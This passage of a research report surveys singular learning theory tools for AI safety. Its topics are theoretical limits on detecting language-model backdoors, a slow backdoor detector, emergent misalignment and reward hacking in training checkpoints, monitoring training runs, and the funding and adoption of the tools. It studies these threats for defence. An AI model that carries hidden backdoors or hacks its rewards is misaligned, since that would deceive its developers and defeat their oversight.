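Judging a whole model at once also has a theoretical limit. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient test of the model that isn't given a triggered input. An LLC estimate is such a test, so a normal estimate could never prove a model free of backdoors.

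Christiano and colleagues therefore study a defender who must decide whether one particular input is a trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed reliably if the backdoor changes a small enough share of inputs. How small depends on how flexible the class of models is. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect because a sample of the model's other answers is less likely to include any that the backdoor has altered. They also show, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no defender with realistic computing power can succeed for every function that a reasonably sized circuit can compute.

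These are worst-case results about an attacker who can modify the model at will. Ordinary training involves no attacker trying to hide anything, and a developer can watch it throughout, so SLT measurements could still be useful evidence, though not a guarantee.

### Arriving in time, at a bearable cost

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the last safe checkpoint typically fell between steps 8 and 24 of a 40-step run. For models with a billion or more parameters, Urdshals and colleagues used ten times as many steps as that run for each LLC estimate, though the steps may differ in size. A developer could pause training during the estimate, but testing the model's behaviour at every checkpoint would probably be cheaper. A long pretraining run leaves more time for these estimates.

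The backdoor detector is also slow. In tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based methods on the smaller model. They suggest running a fast monitor first and sending only the cases it flags to the slower method. On an image classifier, they could cut the draws from 2,000 to about 250 with little loss of accuracy.

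Early warning is possible in principle, because internal structure sometimes forms before the ability it supports. Barez and colleagues report that in language models, circuits for recalling facts form before the models acquire the facts, and attention patterns for syntax precede a jump in grammatical ability. They also report a forecast of reward hacking based on training diagnostics such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of outputs, with a score of 0.82 on the same scale as the backdoor results. None of this work relies on SLT. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that can, at scale, monitor a training run, intervene when a measurement leaves its acceptable range and check the result.

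After detecting a problem, the developer also has to know what to change. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses gradient-based approximations to influence functions to find the training examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment. As predicted, retraining on examples with higher influence scores raised the rate of misalignment, and retraining on examples with lower scores reduced it. The researchers couldn't explain what made the high-scoring examples influential. The scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but choosing data by those qualities worked less well than choosing it by influence score. The most influential examples also differed between models.

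Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had less success with reweighting. They used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affected whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of those examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples, about 2.5% of the data, changed the behaviour much more, and more than rewriting random examples did. The contrast was similar for refusals on safety grounds. Attribution can therefore identify useful examples to change even when reweighting them, as patterning does, isn't the best intervention.

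### An experiment within reach

Emergent misalignment would be a good first test for the SLT tools, because there is already some reason to expect narrow and general misalignment to differ geometrically. A model trained on narrowly harmful data could learn to misbehave only in that area, or it could become generally malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow solution, but that the general one is measurably more stable and efficient. An LLC measures something close to stability when the weights change, so the general solution might have a lower LLC.

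Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute released some checkpoints of models that learned to hack their rewards on coding tasks, which they studied in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Researchers could estimate LLCs and susceptibilities on those checkpoints and on a matched run that never learned to hack its rewards, using the same data and sampler settings. If the estimates for the two runs diverged before any behavioural test could tell the runs apart, that would be the first direct evidence that these tools can detect dangerous structure as it forms. Researchers would need several runs of each kind to rule out chance, and would have to set the alarm threshold before looking at the behaviour.

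## Who uses the tools, and who pays for them

Most of the people who could easily run such an experiment already work on the tools, and for a long time there were very few of them. Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year, and it expected to grow to as many as 12 staff.

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team founded a non-profit called Resolution, originally called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Hoogland and Murfet are among the founders. Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

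A month later it announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Resolution says the grant has a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026), a news outlet.

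### What the grant pays for

The grant is 64 times Timaeus's whole budget for 2025, but it isn't a bet of that size on SLT. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and lists five areas it might cover:

- **Scalable oversight:** ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily judge, such as having two systems debate each other.
- **Learning theory:** SLT, other theories of deep learning, and computational mechanics, which studies the structure a system needs in order to predict a process.
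- **Heuristic arguments:** estimates of what a model knows or will do, including how likely it is to do something very rare.
- **Game theory:** how AI systems behave when their incentives interact.
- **Personas:** simple patterns underlying a model's behaviour.

SLT is one of three subjects in one of these areas. The grant announcement doesn't divide the money between areas, and part of it will pay for AI systems to automate the research and for grants to researchers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, which was probably too soon to have commissioned new tests of any particular tool. The grant is better evidence of confidence in the team and its overall plan than of confidence in the LLC.

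The founders write that SLT might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model most, but not the settings, meaning how the model should behave. They hope scalable oversight will provide the settings. Similarly, in patterning, susceptibilities determine which examples to reweight, but the researchers have to choose the target.

The merger also leaves fewer informed outsiders to judge the tools. The UK institute had been the tools' most prominent outside partner. It funded the compression study and was a partner in the unpublished project on test scores. Irving and several of his colleagues have now joined the tools' makers. They knew the work well, so their decision to join is some evidence in its favour. Resolution acknowledges that its hiring may also worsen a shortage of experienced alignment researchers at other organisations.

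### Applied papers from inside and outside the circle

Papers show who uses the tools better than funding does. An applied paper here is one that estimates an LLC, a susceptibility or a Bayesian influence function for a trained network. At least 14 applied papers from 2025 and 2026 have an author from Timaeus, Resolution or Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne, and at least eight others have no known author from any of the three. These counts rest mainly on 15 searches of the preprint server arXiv, which may have missed some papers.

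This report has not yet discussed three of the eight papers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compares the geometry of a language model with one of its circuits. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the LLC of networks trained to satisfy physical equations. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025) applies the LLC to grokking and other abrupt changes in small models.

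| Paper | Tool | Purpose | Concerned with safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Bayesian influence function | Detecting backdoors and other abnormal processing | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Bayesian influence function, as a second estimator beside EK-FAC | Changing when a model declines to answer | Partly |
| Ji and colleagues | LLC, with a modified sampler | Comparing geometry with a known circuit | Indirectly |
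| Cullen and colleagues | LLC | Explaining grokking | No |
| *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* | LLC | Explaining grokking and similar changes | No |
| *Almost Bayesian* | LLC | Describing how SGD moves | No |
| Cai | LLC and a related variance | Improving the estimator | No |
| *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* | LLC | Analysing networks that solve physical equations | No |

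The backdoor detector is the clearest safety application, but it is a borderline case of work independent of the tools' makers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who built it, work in the University of Melbourne's computing school, while Murfet's group grew out of the university's mathematics department. Their detector builds on the method of Kreer and colleagues, and the work was accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. If the whole university is counted among the makers, seven outside papers remain, and none has safety as its main purpose.

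None of the eight uses susceptibilities or patterning, which have been central to the makers' work since 2025. That may change, since outsiders usually take a few years to adopt a method and the LLC was introduced earlier. So far, all the published evidence that patterning works comes from the people who invented it.

The field looks larger in Shallow Review because it estimates how many people work full-time on all of learning dynamics and developmental interpretability. Its estimate of 10 to 50 includes people who study how models change during training without using SLT. Hoogland or Murfet is an author of five of the 12 outputs it lists. Of the other seven, only one, on learning coefficients and fractals, mentions a quantity from SLT in its title. Others use different tools, such as crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and can compare features across checkpoints.

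### An outside test on a billion-parameter model

Among the outside researchers, Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, have the aim closest to the original 2023 plan. They want to measure models throughout training to detect when and where a mechanism forms, so that developers could monitor a large model's capabilities as they emerge. This requires the geometry to match what the model's components do.

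The researchers began with a circuit they had identified without SLT. It helps Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, choose the closing bracket that matches the most recent unclosed one. They found the circuit's five stages by altering components' outputs and recording how the predictions changed. They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and feed-forward layers) at all 154 published checkpoints.

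The standard sampler wasn't suitable. At the usual localization strength, it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions. Localization strong enough to preserve the predictions outweighed the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted sampling to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

They also worked out how much of an LLC estimate comes from ordinary curvature. If the loss is quadratic, the estimate is

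$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{a_i}{1+a_i}$$

where a_i is the curvature in direction i, multiplied by the inverse temperature and the square of the sampling radius. A steep direction with a_i = 9 adds 0.45 to the estimate, while a nearly flat one with a_i = 0.1 adds about 0.05. The physicist David MacKay used twice this sum in 1992 to count how many of a model's parameters the data determine well. An LLC estimate therefore tells a user something new only to the extent that the loss departs from a quadratic.

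The trace of a component's Fisher information tended to rise and fall with the component's importance to the model's predictions. The median correlation between changes in the two was 0.51, and it held on a separate set of inputs. However, most of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which wouldn't help locate a new mechanism. A version of the estimate that counts tightly constrained directions was more specific to individual components. It tracked changes in importance across components in general but missed the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

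This is encouraging for the general idea that geometry reflects mechanism, but less so for the LLC as the best way to measure it, because the strongest reported link came from the Fisher information, which is much older than these tools. The model also never mastered the task. Its final accuracy on closing brackets was 59.5%, so a skill that a model learns more fully might give a clearer result.

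Yoshinori Watanabe (2026), another outsider, uses the theory without measuring anything. (He is not Sumio Watanabe, who developed SLT.) In *The Off-Support Barrier*, he argues that a rule such as "the agent does not escape its sandbox" concerns situations that the training data don't cover. The learning coefficient depends only on the model and the distribution of its data, so if he is right, even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't show whether the model will obey such a rule. He concludes that developers should enforce hard limits in the software around a model and use training only for softer dispositions.

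### The software

Anyone can estimate an LLC with DevInterp, an open-source Python package that Stan van Wingerden, another founder of Resolution, released with colleagues in 2024. The clearest evidence of its use outside the makers' circle is the work on grokking by Cullen and colleagues. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* also used it, but Timaeus counts that study among its own results. Papers don't show everyone who uses the package, since students and hobbyists may run it without publishing.

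Users of the software still have to choose the sampler settings, which is the difficult part. For the list-sorting networks, the researchers scanned many combinations of settings and looked for a range where the estimate stopped depending on them. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, the step size varied by a factor of 300 across five experiments on small models, and the chains ran for 400 to 2,000 steps.

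Outsiders may also miss warnings about the method. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* describes the estimate as strictly positive because the checkpoint is a local minimum, although Lau and colleagues had warned that it can be negative even at a local minimum.

### The companies that train the largest models

None of these papers is known to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The count covers research papers on the tools, but not these companies' system cards, safety reports or interpretability papers. One of the companies could therefore have tried an LLC, a susceptibility or a Bayesian influence function and either reported it in those documents or kept it private.

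When the tools' makers launched Resolution in June 2026, they wrote that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet managed to affect how deep learning works at frontier scale, meaning in the largest and most capable models. That includes Timaeus, so this was a frank admission about their own record. But they also gave it as a reason for founding a bigger organisation, so they had some incentive to stress how little small groups could achieve.

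Researchers at all three companies have worked on the same problems with other methods:

- At Anthropic, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to trace language models' outputs to training examples.
- At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment.
- At Google DeepMind, researchers helped build TrackStar, which searches a full pretraining dataset for the examples behind an answer.

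The balance is similar in the wider field. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six main orientations in mechanistic interpretability. Their survey has a chapter of about 20 pages on extracting features from models, mostly with sparse autoencoders and related methods, and defines the LLC in a short appendix.

Researchers also need access to a model's weights, because estimating an LLC or a susceptibility requires perturbing them thousands of times. Companies' chat windows and programming interfaces don't allow this, so outsiders can study only models with public weights, such as Pythia and Gemma, unless a developer gives them access. Resolution expects some companies to refuse to share their most advanced models with independent groups that lack strong security, and it plans to pay for that security out of its larger budget. It has ruled out large training runs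 of its own, so it will need a company's cooperation to study a frontier model during training.
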